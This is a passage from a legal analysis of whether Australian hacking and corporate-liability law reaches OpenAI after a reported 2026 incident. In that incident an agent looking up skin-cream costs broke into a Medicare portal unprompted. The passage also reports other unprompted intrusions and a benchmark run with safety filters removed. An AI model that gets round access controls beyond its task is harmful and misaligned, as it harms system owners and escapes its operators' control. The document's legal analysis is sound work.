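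Ryan Calo, co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, described a similar threshold for American law. He said a company would have to be at least reckless, which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead regardless (Tech Policy Lab, *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says*, 2026). Australian recklessness requires less than this, and Calo's standard is closer to what the Australian Code calls intention or knowledge.

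If an agent broke into a website only once in a million runs, a developer with billions of runs, like OpenAI, could be almost sure that a break-in would happen eventually, even though one was very unlikely in any particular run. Part 10.7 does not settle whether being almost sure of an eventual break-in amounts to intending the one that occurred. The wording of section 478.1 favours the developer, because the defendant must intend to cause "the access", which seems to mean a particular intrusion.

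### What OpenAI could have foreseen in June

Even recklessness would require evidence of what people at OpenAI were aware of before the intrusion, and the public evidence is mixed. Voss relies on a paper of 11 May 2026, with OpenAI staff among its sixteen authors, about ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests how well AI agents can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model captured 210 "flags", the targets that show an attack has succeeded, but only 120 counted because it captured the other 90 using a different vulnerability from the one assigned. When the researchers switched the normal safety filters back on, the filters blocked every exploit attempt.

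The paper appeared more than five weeks before the Medicare intrusion. It is good evidence that people at OpenAI knew its models could find unexpected ways into a system and that safeguards made a large difference. But the researchers had told those agents to attack software, which is considerably different from an agent breaking into a health statistics portal while looking for the cost of skin creams.

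Incidents outside the laboratory, such as the probing that Transluce found, are closer to the Medicare case. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) relayed a New York Times report of at least four more incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to hack government and university websites without being told to. One attempt was in May, so OpenAI would have had a clear warning before June if anyone there had noticed it at the time. The published accounts don't show that anyone did, and the company's slow discovery of the Medicare intrusion suggests that it was not watching closely.

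Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University in Melbourne, thinks nobody should have been surprised. She told Information Age that it was "a bit disingenuous" to call the behaviour misaligned, because the models "are programmed to overcome obstacles". This is a fair point about training in general, but it is weaker evidence of recklessness. A prosecutor has to prove that the accused was aware of a substantial risk of break-ins, not merely aware that the model was persistent.

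In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals so that it could measure their hacking ability. Voss reports that several people have defended the company by comparing this to removing a car's brakes for a crash test, which does not make the crash a crime. The comparison is weaker for the Medicare incident, because OpenAI was training a model to find public information on an internet full of other people's computers, whereas crash tests are normally kept off public roads.

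Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI's cyber security was "woeful" and that the company could easily have stopped the hacks. He wants Australia to prosecute it. If his account is accurate, OpenAI was negligent, but no offence in Part 10.7 is based on negligence.

British law has a similar gap. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend to secure unauthorised access. The firm asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system capable of real cyber harm should be a crime. Part 10.7 of Australia's Criminal Code contains no such offence either.

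### Two users with the same agent

Existing hacking offences apply much more easily when the user wants the AI agent to break in. Suppose a company sacks a salesman and cancels his login. He tells an AI agent to get into the company's customer database and copy it. The agent gets in through a flaw in the login page and gives him the customers' names.

The salesman has committed the offence in section 478.1. His instruction contributed substantially to the access, he intended it, and he knew he had no right to it. He is liable even though the agent chose the method and even if he could not have explained it. If he told the agent to scramble the records as well, section 477.2 would raise the maximum sentence from two years to ten. Even if the agent failed, prosecutors could consider a charge of attempt, which the Code rules out for section 477.1 but not for section 478.1. They might have better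 evidence than in most hacking cases, since the salesman typed his intention into a product that may well have kept a record.

Suppose instead that a tenant asks the same agent for average rents in her suburb, and the agent uses the same kind of flaw to get the figures from a property company's subscription database. The company has suffered the same kind of intrusion as the salesman's employer. But the tenant assumed the figures were public. She did not intend to enter a restricted system and did not know that the agent had, so she is not guilty under section 478.1. A warning in the product's terms that the agent might ignore access restrictions could at most make her reckless, which is not enough for this offence.

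She would be in much the same position as the salesman if the agent had stopped at the login page, told her that the site required a subscription and that it had found a way around this, and asked whether to continue, and she had clicked "yes". The offence therefore applies more easily to a user whose agent asks permission than to one whose agent proceeds without asking. An operator that monitors its agents closely also runs a greater risk of acquiring the knowledge that the offence requires than one that does not monitor them.

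## How a company can be guilty when a machine did the act

The salesman and the tenant were individuals, so a court could ask what each of them had in mind. A company has no mind of its own, so Australian law mostly attributes to it the states of mind of the people who work for it, under rules in Part 2.5 of the Criminal Code. These rules can apply to a company whose employee uses an AI agent to commit a crime on its behalf. They work badly when the agent does something that nobody at the company wanted or knew about, because there may be no guilty mind to attribute to the company.

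Section 12.1 applies the Code to companies in the same way as to individuals, with any necessary changes. A company can commit any offence, including one that carries only a prison term, for which the court imposes a fine instead. The maximum fine for a company is generally five times the maximum for an individual.

### Whether software can be an "agent"

Under section 12.2, a physical element of an offence counts as the company's own if an "employee, agent or officer" commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their job or authority. Suppose a travel firm pays a woman to collect competitors' prices, and she logs in to a rival's database with a stolen password. If that falls within the scope of her job, her access counts as the firm's.

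In law, an agent is someone who acts for somebody else, such as an estate agent who sells a family's house. The software industry uses the word differently. The law firm Thomson Geer's *Agency reimagined* (2026) treats it as an open question whether legal agency can apply when the apparent decision maker is neither a human nor a company. But the Governance Institute of Australia's *What boards need to know about AI agents* distinguishes AI agents from employees and "agents in the legal sense", and expects Australian law to treat AI agents as part of an organisation's IT systems.

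The wording of the Code supports the Governance Institute. Section 12.3 refers to what an employee, agent or officer "believed on reasonable grounds", and section 12.6 calls such an agent "another person". Section 10.1, a defence about outside causes, mentions another person separately from "a non-human act or event", and an intrusion by software fits the non-human category much better. A court would probably not treat OpenAI's model as the company's agent under section 12.2, even if the industry calls it an agent.

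The Code also requires conduct to be voluntary, meaning a product of the will of the person whose conduct it is. A prosecutor who called the break-in the model's own conduct would have to explain whose will produced it. It is simpler to argue that the conduct was OpenAI's, namely running the model and connecting it to the internet.

The law allows a company to be guilty when a machine did the act. *12.2 Physical elements*, part of the Attorney-General's Department's guide to the Code for practitioners, explains that section 12.2 is not the only way to connect a company with an act. A company causes pollution if it lets a pollutant escape from its plant, and the prosecution need not identify the worker responsible. Similarly, a court could find that OpenAI itself caused the access to the Medicare portal, especially as Part 10.7 requires only a substantial contribution.

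Astris Law's *AI agent liability* reaches a similar result from a civil case. In 2020 the Federal Court held the hotel-comparison company Trivago liable under consumer law over a website that ranked hotel offers by algorithm, treating the company as responsible for its own software. But a company can be liable for misleading consumers without intending to, so the case helps with the physical elements of a crime and very little with intention or knowledge.

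The status of the software would matter more under a new offence with no fault element. There, section 10.1 excuses a defendant if a person or non-human event outside the defendant's control caused the physical element and the defendant could not reasonably have guarded against it. Section 12.6 denies companies this excuse when the person was their own employee, agent or officer. If AI agents are not legal agents, section 12.6 would not apply, and a developer could argue that its model's behaviour was a non-human event outside its control. It would still have trouble showing that it could not reasonably have guarded against the behaviour of a system it had built.

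### Where a company's state of mind comes from

Under section 12.3, a company has the required fault element of intention, knowledge or recklessness if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. The section gives four ways to prove this.

| Source of the fault | What the prosecution proves | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | The board carried out the conduct intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, or authorised or permitted the offence | Recklessness is not enough if the offence requires intention or knowledge |
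| High managerial agent | The same, for someone senior enough that their conduct fairly represents company policy | The same, and the company has a defence if it proves due diligence |
| A bad corporate culture | A culture directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance with the law in question | Probably requires an individual who also had the fault element |
| No culture of compliance | The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance | Probably the same |

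A corporate culture can be an attitude, policy, rule or practice, and it need only exist in the part of the company where the activity takes place. An AI company might have a written policy that agents must stop when a website refuses them. If the research team routinely let agents continue, and managers praised the results, a court could give that practice more weight than the policy. The court could also consider what the team reasonably believed managers would accept.

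These rules are still in use. JD Supra's *Australian Government Passes New Hate Crime Legislation* advised businesses in March 2026 that their corporate culture could make them liable under new federal offences.

Under the separate rule for negligence in section 12.4, a company can be criminally negligent even if no individual was. A court can add together the conduct of any number of employees, agents and officers and ask whether the company was negligent as a whole. Suppose one engineer gives an AI agent open internet access, another switches off a filter, and a third forgets to circulate a worrying test result. Each lapse might be minor, but a company that allowed all three could be criminally negligent. Poor supervision of staff and poor systems for passing on information both count as evidence of negligence.

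Toby Walsh's complaint to Information Age about OpenAI's poor oversight would fit this rule well, but the hacking offences do not use negligence.

Section 12.3 has no matching rule for combining what different employees know. Suppose one employee knows only that an agent can get past login pages, and another knows only that it is about to visit a government portal with a login page. If the agent breaks in, it is hard to say that the company knew it would, although a single employee with both facts might have known. Large AI companies routinely divide work this way.

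### Commission by proxy and complicity

The Code has other rules that make one person responsible for what another did. Under section 11.3, on commission by proxy, a defendant is guilty of an offence if he procures another person to do what would have been that offence had he done it himself, and if he has the fault element for every physical element of the offence.

The Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency* illustrates the idea with an English case from 1840. A mother gave her baby's nurse a vial of poison, told her it was medicine and asked her to give it to the baby. The nurse did not, but the nurse's five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The law treated the boy's act as the mother's, and she was guilty of murder.

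An AI agent looks like a modern version of the boy, since it can do the harmful act without a guilty mind. But section 11.3 requires "another person". According to *Commonwealth offences*, the Judicial Commission of NSW's handbook for judges, a New South Wales court held in *DPP (Cth) v Ingram* (2025) that the prosecution need not prove the proxy was innocent, and that the old common law of "innocent agency" is not part of the Code. The proxy's state of mind therefore doesn't matter, but the proxy must still be a person. If anything, the decision makes it harder to extend the section to machines by appealing to the older law.

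Prosecutors would seldom need to rely on section 11.3. A salesman who sends an AI agent into his former employer's database has caused the access himself, just as he would have with a simpler hacking tool. Even if software counted as a person, section 11.3 would not help in an accidental case, because the defendant must have the fault elements and must have intentionally brought about the conduct. OpenAI did not procure a break-in by asking about skin medicines unless someone there intended one.

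Complicity under section 11.2 applies to a person who "aids, abets, counsels or procures" an offence by another person. The prosecution must prove that the other person committed the offence, including its fault elements. An AI model cannot commit an offence, so its developer cannot be its accomplice.

A developer can, however, be the accomplice of a human customer. Suppose the salesman tells a support engineer why he wants to enter the database, and the engineer helps him remove the agent's safeguards. The engineer could be guilty as an accomplice even if the police never catch the salesman. To convict the developer as well, the prosecution would have to attribute the engineer's intention to the company under section 12.3.

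An accomplice must intend to help with an offence, but need only be reckless about which offence the other person goes on to commit. A developer that deliberately helps a criminal may therefore be liable for a worse crime than it had in mind. Suspecting that some customers will misuse a product is not enough, so a developer that sells a general-purpose agent to the public, expecting a few criminals among the buyers, probably isn't complicit in what they do.

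### The argument that there is a gap

Blaine Hattie's objection to using the hacking offences against AI agents becomes a broader argument once combined with Part 2.5:

1. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit an offence or have a state of mind that counts under the Code.
2. A company can have intention, knowledge or recklessness only if the law can attribute it from a human being.
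3. When an agent breaks into a system and nobody at the company foresaw it, no human being there had the required state of mind.
4. The company is therefore not guilty of any offence that requires intention, knowledge or recklessness.

If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows. They are not equally secure.

#### The machine has no guilty mind

Some legal scholars think lawyers dismiss the idea of machine intention too readily. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), which does not focus on Australian law, argues that legal intent has never been simply a description of a person's mental state. Courts infer intent from behaviour, impute it to companies and sometimes invent it, because it helps them allocate blame and manage risk. On this view, an AI system's lack of an inner life does not settle whether the law can treat its conduct as intentional.

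*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes measuring how far a system functions like an intentional actor. The paper is concerned with "attribution failure", which can arise when a system appears to act purposefully but its developers lack the mental state that the law requires.

The functional view is a good answer to the claim that machine intention is inconceivable, but it does not change the Code, which defines intention and knowledge by what a person means, believes or is aware of. Even if a court accepted that OpenAI's model intended to enter the Medicare server, it would still need a rule attributing that intention to OpenAI before it could convict the company on that basis.

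Parliament could write such a rule, providing, for example, that a company knows whatever its agent's records show about a website refusing the agent access. A developer would then "know" of thousands of refusals that no employee had read about. That would close much of the gap, but knowledge would mean something quite different for a company than for a person.

#### Attribution needs a human being

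Australian lawyers disagree most about whether a company's fault must come from a human being. The legal scholar Eric Colvin argued in 1995 that the fault element can be found in a company's culture "even though it is not present in any individual". If he is right, a prosecutor could prove fault without finding a guilty employee, by showing that the company had a culture of ignoring access controls, or perhaps that it never built a culture of respecting them.

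The Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence* rejects Colvin's reading. It gives the example of a construction company with a poor safety culture, whose crane driver breaks the safety rules and kills a rigger. The company could be guilty of manslaughter through negligence. On Colvin's reading, it is hard to see why the company would not also be guilty of murder, since the same culture would supply an intention to kill. The department concludes that some employee or other agent must have had the intention, knowledge or recklessness, and that the culture then makes that state of mind the company's.

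The guide also relies on the wording of section 12.3, which refers to a company authorising or permitting "the commission of the offence". This suggests that somebody else commits an offence first. The department reads "permitted" as requiring actual permission, so failing to prevent something is not enough. On that reading, a developer does not permit an agent to hack just by giving it too much freedom.

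Colvin also argues from the wording of the provisions. The two on corporate culture do not mention an individual's state of mind, whereas those on directors and senior managers do. Bant and Faugno (2024) also look for a company's state of mind in the company itself. Their *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality* defends corporate culture as a tool for regulators alongside "systems intentionality", the theory that a company's systems and practices reveal what it intends. In *Caught in the Act*, Kerr makes the related complaint that banks act partly through computer programs and collective decisions, which the existing rules do not easily accommodate.

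These theories suit an AI company better than a search for one guilty employee does. If a company builds a system that rewards agents for getting past every obstacle, and keeps it running after repeated intrusions, it seems artificial to say that the company intended nothing because no individual approved the latest intrusion. But the crane example is a serious problem for Colvin's reading of the present Code. Without a further test, that reading would attribute the same state of mind to a careless company and a malicious one. A criminal court would be more likely to follow the department than Colvin, though the department's guide is only an opinion that does not bind judges.

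The department that wrote the guide must now carry out recommendation 8. If its officials still think section 12.3 requires a guilty individual, they have a reason to recommend new law. They could also propose amending the section so that corporate culture alone is enough to establish fault for specified AI offences.

Even on Colvin's reading, the Medicare case would not be easy to prove, because the prosecution would need evidence of the culture in the part of OpenAI that ran the model. The reduced safeguards and slow detection suggest weak controls, but they do not show that staff thought unauthorised access was acceptable. Internal messages, training instructions and the company's reaction to earlier incidents would be much better evidence.

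#### Nobody foresaw the intrusion

The third premise is factual and will often be false. Companies test their models, receive complaints and read logs, so an engineer may have foreseen an intrusion that surprised the board. OpenAI's security team documented the Medicare intrusion in August. If the company had then run the same model with the same settings and it had entered another portal, nobody could fairly have called the second intrusion unforeseen.

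A warning usually proves recklessness at most. Section 12.3 expressly bars prosecutors from using a board's or senior manager's recklessness to prove intention or knowledge, and the department infers a similar limit for corporate culture in its guide. Even many warnings would therefore not automatically support a charge under section 478.1.

The warnings might also help prove intention, not just recklessness. The Judicial Commission's handbook describes High Court cases, including *Smith v The Queen* (2017), that allow a jury to infer intention from awareness of a risk. For example, a traveller may carry a suitcase for a stranger without knowing that it contains drugs. If he was aware of a significant or real chance that it did, the jury may infer that he intended to import them, provided it is satisfied that this is the only reasonable inference. The handbook adds that the High Court agreed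 in December 2025 to hear an appeal in *Ko v R* about how judges should explain this to juries, so the details may change.

A prosecutor could try the same reasoning on an AI company. Suppose a research director reads that an agent breaks into restricted databases in one run out of five, then sends it to collect data from a site with similar protections. A jury might infer that she intended the access, and could then easily find that she knew it was unauthorised. If she was senior enough to represent company policy, section 12.3 could attribute her state of mind to the company, though the company could raise a due diligence defence.

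The argument is much weaker if break-ins are rare, because the director then has the obvious innocent explanation that she wanted the data and didn't expect a break-in. The public evidence about June 2026 seems to fit this case better.

There is therefore a gap in the law, but it is narrower than the argument first suggests. Where an offence requires intention or knowledge, the gap covers intrusions that no responsible person at the company intended or knew about. An offence based on negligence could cover many of these through section 12.4, without requiring a theory of machine minds. Some would still fall outside the criminal law because a company can take good care and still have an accident, but few people would regard that as a defect.

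### The Law Reform Commission's proposals

Lawyers were complaining about Part 2.5 well before AI agents became a problem. The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), which advises the federal government on changing the law, reviewed it in 2019 and 2020. Christian Porter, then Attorney-General, pointed out in the review's terms of reference that Part 2.5 was complex and had difficulties as a way of attributing criminal responsibility to companies (reprinted in ALRC final report, 2020).

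About 65% of the legislation the ALRC reviewed expressly excluded Part 2.5, according to JD Supra's *Rebalancing Criminal and Civil Regulation*. Most of those statutes used versions of an older method from the Trade Practices Act 1974. A company could therefore face different tests for its state of mind depending on which federal offence the prosecutor chose.

In its 2019 discussion paper, the ALRC proposed replacing Part 2.5 with a single method for deciding when a company is liable. The conduct and state of mind of a company's "associates", a broad group that included officers and employees, would count as the company's. The company could defend itself by showing due diligence. Prosecutors would no longer have had to prove that a guilty employee was senior or that the company had a bad culture.

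The ALRC's final report, which parliament received on 31 August 2020, moved away from some of the more radical ideas in the discussion paper, according to Wootton, Wong and Phoustanis (2020) in *ALRC takes a measured approach in its final report*. The report contained draft amendments to Part 2.5 and, according to AICD's *Release of ALRC final report on Australia’s corporate criminal responsibility regime*, kept a role for corporate culture. The AICD, which represents company directors, supported a standard test with some exceptions. Zhang (2020), in *Unjust and unfair corporate responsibility laws must be reformed*, counted 20 recommendations, intended to simplify the law and focus criminal punishment on the worst corporate conduct.

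The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, criticised the attribution proposals. Its president, Pauline Wright, told Money Management that they did not fit the principle that, for the most serious offences, the prosecution must prove an intention to commit the crime. The same objection would apply to any AI reform that treated a company as intending whatever its software did.

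Parliament has not adopted the ALRC's single test. Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2026* (2026) still gives the "employee, agent or officer" rule as current law.

Adopting the proposals would have made some AI cases easier to prosecute. If a junior engineer had watched an agent break into a portal and let it continue, the 2019 version would have attributed her knowledge to the company unless the company proved due diligence. Under the present rules, the prosecution would also have to prove something about the company's culture, since she is not a senior manager. But the proposal still depended on an associate's state of mind, so there would have been no knowledge to attribute if no engineer was watching.

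## Why OpenAI has not been charged

Prosecutors have not charged OpenAI over the Medicare intrusion, and it is unclear why. In September, Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences". In November, the Guardian reported that the company would not face criminal penalties. The difficulty of proving fault could explain this, but that is an inference from the law, and the government is not known to have given this reason.

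### From September to December

Albanese made his first promises at the New York press conference on 24 September. According to the official transcript, *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), he set up a taskforce under PM&C to carry out the rapid review and said its report would consider "possible law enforcement and legislative responses". He also said the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. He referred the incident to parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence.

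These were promises to look into the matter, but news reports made them sound firmer. *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that the inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI. The headline of Combs (2026), *OpenAI 'will face legal consequences' after hack, Australia's PM says*, went further. But Information Age quoted Albanese as saying "There will obviously be legal consequences on it", which doesn't specify who would face them or what kind of law he meant. A new AI law is arguably a legal consequence, but most people who heard him would have expected some action against OpenAI.

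The taskforce was not well suited to deciding whether to prosecute. PM&C had asked it whether current offences were good enough, not whether OpenAI was guilty. None of its named members was a police force or a prosecutor. It could recommend a referral but could not charge anyone. Albanese's opening statement did not say who would provide the urgent advice on offences.

A referral is a request for the police to look into a matter. They can decline it or investigate without one. Services Australia could have gone to the police as the victim, but a spokesperson refused to tell Information Age whether it would do so while investigations were under way.

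The parliamentary committee couldn't charge anyone either, and the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 generally bars prosecutors from using what a witness tells a committee as evidence against that witness or the witness's company. Prosecutors could try to use the apology on OpenAI's website, but probably not the one Jason Kwon gave to the inquiry in October.

The only report of the outcome is second-hand. Bot Mutiny, summarising the Guardian's article of 10 November, wrote that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over the incident. The summary does not identify who made this decision or give a reason. Neither the summary nor The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026), a news agency report on the same announcement, mentions a police referral. The taskforce may have advised against a referral, the police may have declined one, or prosecutors may have examined the evidence and decided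 not to proceed.

On the same day, McGuirk (2026) wrote in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian laws. Albanese had promised urgent advice on that question almost seven weeks earlier. The advice may exist but not be public, since governments usually keep legal advice confidential.

On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age reported on them on 1 December. It listed a taskforce, a rapid review and more momentum for AI legislation as the results of the incident, but did not list a prosecution.

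The reported outcome may not be final. The Crimes Act 1914 sets no time limit for prosecuting a company for an offence as serious as the one in section 478.1. If evidence from the agent's logs or a whistleblower showed that someone at OpenAI had watched the intrusion and let it continue, police could still investigate and prosecutors could bring a charge.

### How federal prosecutors decide

In a case like this, the police would normally investigate and send their evidence to the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions, an independent office that conducts federal prosecutions. The Prime Minister does not decide whom to prosecute. The Attorney-General can give the Director instructions, but must put them in writing and make them public.

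The Attorney-General might also have to consent to any charges because OpenAI is American. Under the Criminal Code, prosecutors need this consent to charge a foreign company for conduct that took place wholly overseas. However, the Code treats sending an electronic communication into Australia as conduct that takes place partly in Australia. If OpenAI's agent was running in the United States and sent its instructions to an Australian server, prosecutors could argue that they did not need consent.

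The Director's *Prosecution Policy of the Commonwealth* sets two tests, and a case must pass both.

The first test requires some evidence for every element of the offence and a reasonable prospect of conviction. Showing that the suspect probably did it is not enough, so the prosecutor has to consider how the case would go in court, including whether witnesses would be believable, whether a judge would exclude any evidence and what the defence would argue.

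On the public evidence, a case against OpenAI under section 478.1 would fail because nothing published shows that a person at the company intended the access or knew it was unauthorised. Much of the material that might show this is presumably in the United States, so police would probably need OpenAI's cooperation or help from American authorities to get it.

The second test is whether a prosecution would be in the public interest. For example, a man who guesses his sick mother's email password without her permission, to find her doctor's phone number, may well have committed an offence. Few prosecutors would take him to court, even if he admitted it.

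Under the policy, prosecutors consider how serious the offence was, how much harm it did and how blameworthy the suspect was. They also consider the need to deter others, the degree of public concern, the suspect's cooperation, the likely cost of a trial and whether an alternative to prosecution would work as well. They must ignore any political advantage or disadvantage to the government, so neither Albanese's anger at OpenAI in September nor any embarrassment over Services Australia's own slow response could properly influence the decision whether to charge the company.

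The Queenslander reported that the government wants to punish unsafe AI companies without discouraging them from investing in Australia. The article was about how large future penalties should be, and it did not link investment to the lack of charges against OpenAI over the June breach.

### The arguments for prosecuting

The experts who called for action in September mostly made arguments that fall under the public-interest test. Dana McKay told Information Age that letting the hack go "unchallenged" would "set a poor social precedent". She noted that reports described it as the first known autonomous AI attack on a foreign government, and she expected more. This is an argument for deterrence, because if other developers see that an intrusion leads only to an apology, they have less reason to pay for better controls.

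Toby Walsh argued that OpenAI was to blame because prevention was easy. He said a developer can stop its agents from hacking other people's websites by disconnecting their computer from the internet, and should supervise them properly if it leaves them connected. He also wanted the company's officers held accountable. Disconnection would have interfered with this research, since OpenAI was training its model to find information online, but the company could have restricted which sites the model could reach or used software to detect attack techniques.

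Both arguments are reasonable, but neither satisfies the first test. Walsh describes serious carelessness, which the hacking offences do not cover, and the need for deterrence cannot make up for the lack of evidence about what someone knew.

OpenAI says its models took actions it did not intend. The company did not respond when Information Age asked whether it expected to have broken any laws. If its claim about intention is true, a charge under section 478.1 would fail.

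The government's description of the harm also favours OpenAI, though only under the second test. On 10 November, Albanese told reporters that the direct implications were "minor" and that nobody's personal details had been taken. McGuirk reported that information taken from the portal has since been made public. Section 478.1 does not require harm, so these facts would not be a defence, but they would make a long and expensive trial harder to justify.

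The likely sentence may also help explain why OpenAI has not been charged. For a company, an offence with a two-year maximum prison term carries a maximum fine of 600 penalty units, which was roughly $200,000 per offence in June 2026. That is a small sum for OpenAI, which Walsh called a trillion-dollar company. A conviction might have mattered more to OpenAI than the fine, especially if it made governments reluctant to buy its products.

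Some factors favoured prosecution. The press release of 10 November called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", and the public was plainly concerned. If the police had strong evidence of knowledge, a prosecutor could reasonably decide that the first known case of its kind deserved a trial despite the minor harm. Without that evidence, the prosecutor would not need to consider whether the case deserved a trial.

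### The questions Albanese did not answer

At the press conference on 10 November, a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law. Albanese did not answer directly, according to Information Age.

OpenAI might have committed an offence that prosecutors could not prove, or one they could prove but thought not worth pursuing. It is also possible that nobody asked them to consider the case.

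The reason OpenAI has not been charged matters for recommendation 8 because it affects what needs updating. If the existing offences did not cover what OpenAI did, parliament may need to create a new one. If the police lacked evidence, a rule requiring AI companies to keep their agents' logs and hand them over might help more. If prosecutors decided that the harm was too minor to justify a trial, they could make the same decision under a new offence, because the public-interest test would still apply.

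Albanese also left open whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws. The Queenslander reported that he did not say whether either the hack or the slow disclosure would bring penalties.

Part 10.7 of the Criminal Code does not require a company to notify the government when it discovers that its agent has entered someone's server, so keeping quiet about it is not a hacking offence. According to McGuirk, the planned duty to notify the government rapidly would cover "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions. OpenAI's four-week delay would probably have breached that duty, unless the final rules define "rapidly" very generously.

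It is much harder to predict whether the hack itself would have been an offence under the new law. That depends on what harm the law covers and what precautions it requires, and the government has not published draft provisions on either.

### Why a new offence would not apply to June 2026

Even if parliament created an offence that covered the June incident, prosecutors could not ordinarily use it against OpenAI for that incident, because criminal laws normally apply only to what people do after the law starts. Australian courts presume that parliament intended this unless an Act clearly provides otherwise, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty Australia has joined, prohibits convicting people of acts that were not crimes at the time.

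The main reason is fairness, since people need to be able to find out what the law forbids before they act. In June, OpenAI could have looked up the hacking offences, but it had no way to find out which steps an Australian court would consider reasonable under an offence that did not exist. A new law also cannot deter what the company has already done.

The same rule applies to heavier penalties. If parliament raised the maximum sentence under section 478.1 next year, the Crimes Act would limit the increase to offences committed after the change. Backdating a new attribution rule that made it easier to prove a company's knowledge would raise similar problems.

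Australia's constitution does not forbid retrospective criminal laws. In *Polyukhovich v Commonwealth* (1991), the High Court upheld a 1988 law that allowed trials for war crimes committed in Europe during the Second World War. After the Bali bombings of 12 October 2002, parliament made it an Australian offence to murder an Australian overseas, and backdated the offence to 1 October. In both cases, the conduct was murder or something equally grave, and nobody could plausibly claim to have thought it lawful. Backdating a duty to supervise AI agents, in response to one of them taking some statistics and source code, would be much harder to defend.

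A new law could still affect how companies deal with old incidents. Suppose a reporting duty starts in July 2027, and a month later a developer discovers that its agent broke into a hospital's website in 2026. Parliament could require the developer to report the break-in and punish it for failing to do so, because the failure would happen after the law started. OpenAI has already reported the Medicare intrusion, so such a duty would be unlikely to lead to a charge over it.

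## The proposed offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model

The "failure to prevent" offence in recommendation 8 would let prosecutors avoid most of the difficulty over intention and knowledge and focus on the precautions a company took before its AI model did something harmful. Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery, and officials could copy much of its structure. But that offence depends on a human associate committing a crime, which an AI model cannot do. Parliament would have to write a new definition of harmful conduct by a model, which would determine whether the offence covers an intrusion like the one in June 2026.

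### The elements in the review's wording

The offence that the reviewers described, in wording that Information Age quotes, has three elements:

- The company is responsible for developing the model.
- The model engages in harmful conduct.
- The company fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

OpenAI built and trained the model that entered the Medicare portal, so it would clearly meet the development requirement. The harmful conduct requirement is less clear, because the reviewers wrote first of "harmful conduct" and then of "that harm", which leaves it uncertain whether anyone must actually suffer harm. If an agent broke into a hospital's medication records and left without changing anything, many people would call that harmful conduct, although it hurt no patient.

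The requirement to take reasonable steps is the main change from the hacking offences. Section 478.1 requires a prosecutor to prove what somebody at the company meant and knew, whereas under the new offence the prosecutor could compare what the company did with what a sensible developer would have done. A developer that had not taken such steps could not answer the charge just by showing that it only wanted public statistics.

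Careless drafting could remove this advantage. If parliament enacted the reviewers' sentence as written, the Criminal Code's default requirement of recklessness would probably apply, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the company was aware of a substantial risk that its model would behave harmfully. Drafters could avoid this by specifying negligence, or by removing the fault element through strict or absolute liability. An honest and reasonable mistake about the facts is a defence under strict liability but not under absolute liability.

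The criminal lawyer Avinash Singh told Taylor that no current offence covers harm that AI causes "without human intent or negligence", and that the proposed reforms are meant to fill this gap. A reasonable-steps test would fill only part of it, because a company that had taken every reasonable step would be innocent, however bad the harm. The offence would mainly add liability for carelessness. It would cover areas such as hacking, where no federal offence is based on negligence, and possibly lapses too small to count as criminal negligence.

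### The foreign bribery offence

The closest Australian precedent is the offence of failing to prevent bribery of a foreign public official, in section 70.5A of the Criminal Code. It took effect on 8 September 2024 under the *Crimes Legislation Amendment (Combatting Foreign Bribery) Act 2024*.

Suppose an Australian engineering company has a subsidiary overseas, and the subsidiary bribes a minister to win a contract to build a port. The directors in Melbourne know nothing about it. To convict the parent company under section 70.5A, the prosecution must prove three things:

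- The defendant is a company of a kind the section covers, such as a trading corporation.
- An "associate" of the company bribed a foreign public official, or did something overseas that would have been that crime in Australia.
- The associate did so for the company's profit or gain.

Associates include a company's officers, employees, agents, contractors and subsidiaries, and anyone else who performs services for it. "Profit or gain" is also broad. Hamman and Greiss note in *Crimes Legislation Amendment (Combatting Foreign Bribery) Bill 2023* that the government's explanation of the bill gave the example of a company that benefits only because it owns the subsidiary that gained from the bribe.

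Absolute liability applies to these elements, so the prosecution does not have to show that the directors knew about or suspected the bribe. It still has to prove the associate's crime, including the intention to influence the official improperly, but the associate need not have been convicted first.

#### Adequate procedures and the burden of proof

The parent company has a defence if it proves on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) that it had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent its associates from bribing foreign officials. If the evidence on the procedures were evenly balanced, the company would lose.

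The reviewers' wording for AI instead makes the failure to take reasonable steps part of the offence, so under the Code's general rules the prosecution would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence on that point were evenly balanced, the developer would be acquitted. Parliament could put the burden on the developer, but it would have to say so expressly.

A good practical argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it holds the logs, test results and internal messages and knows what they mean. But the Senate's Scrutiny of Bills Committee expects a government to justify any reversal of the burden of proof, as Hamman and Greiss note. A compromise would be an evidential burden. The developer would have to point to evidence suggesting a reasonable possibility that its precautions were good enough, and the prosecution would then have to prove that they were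 not.

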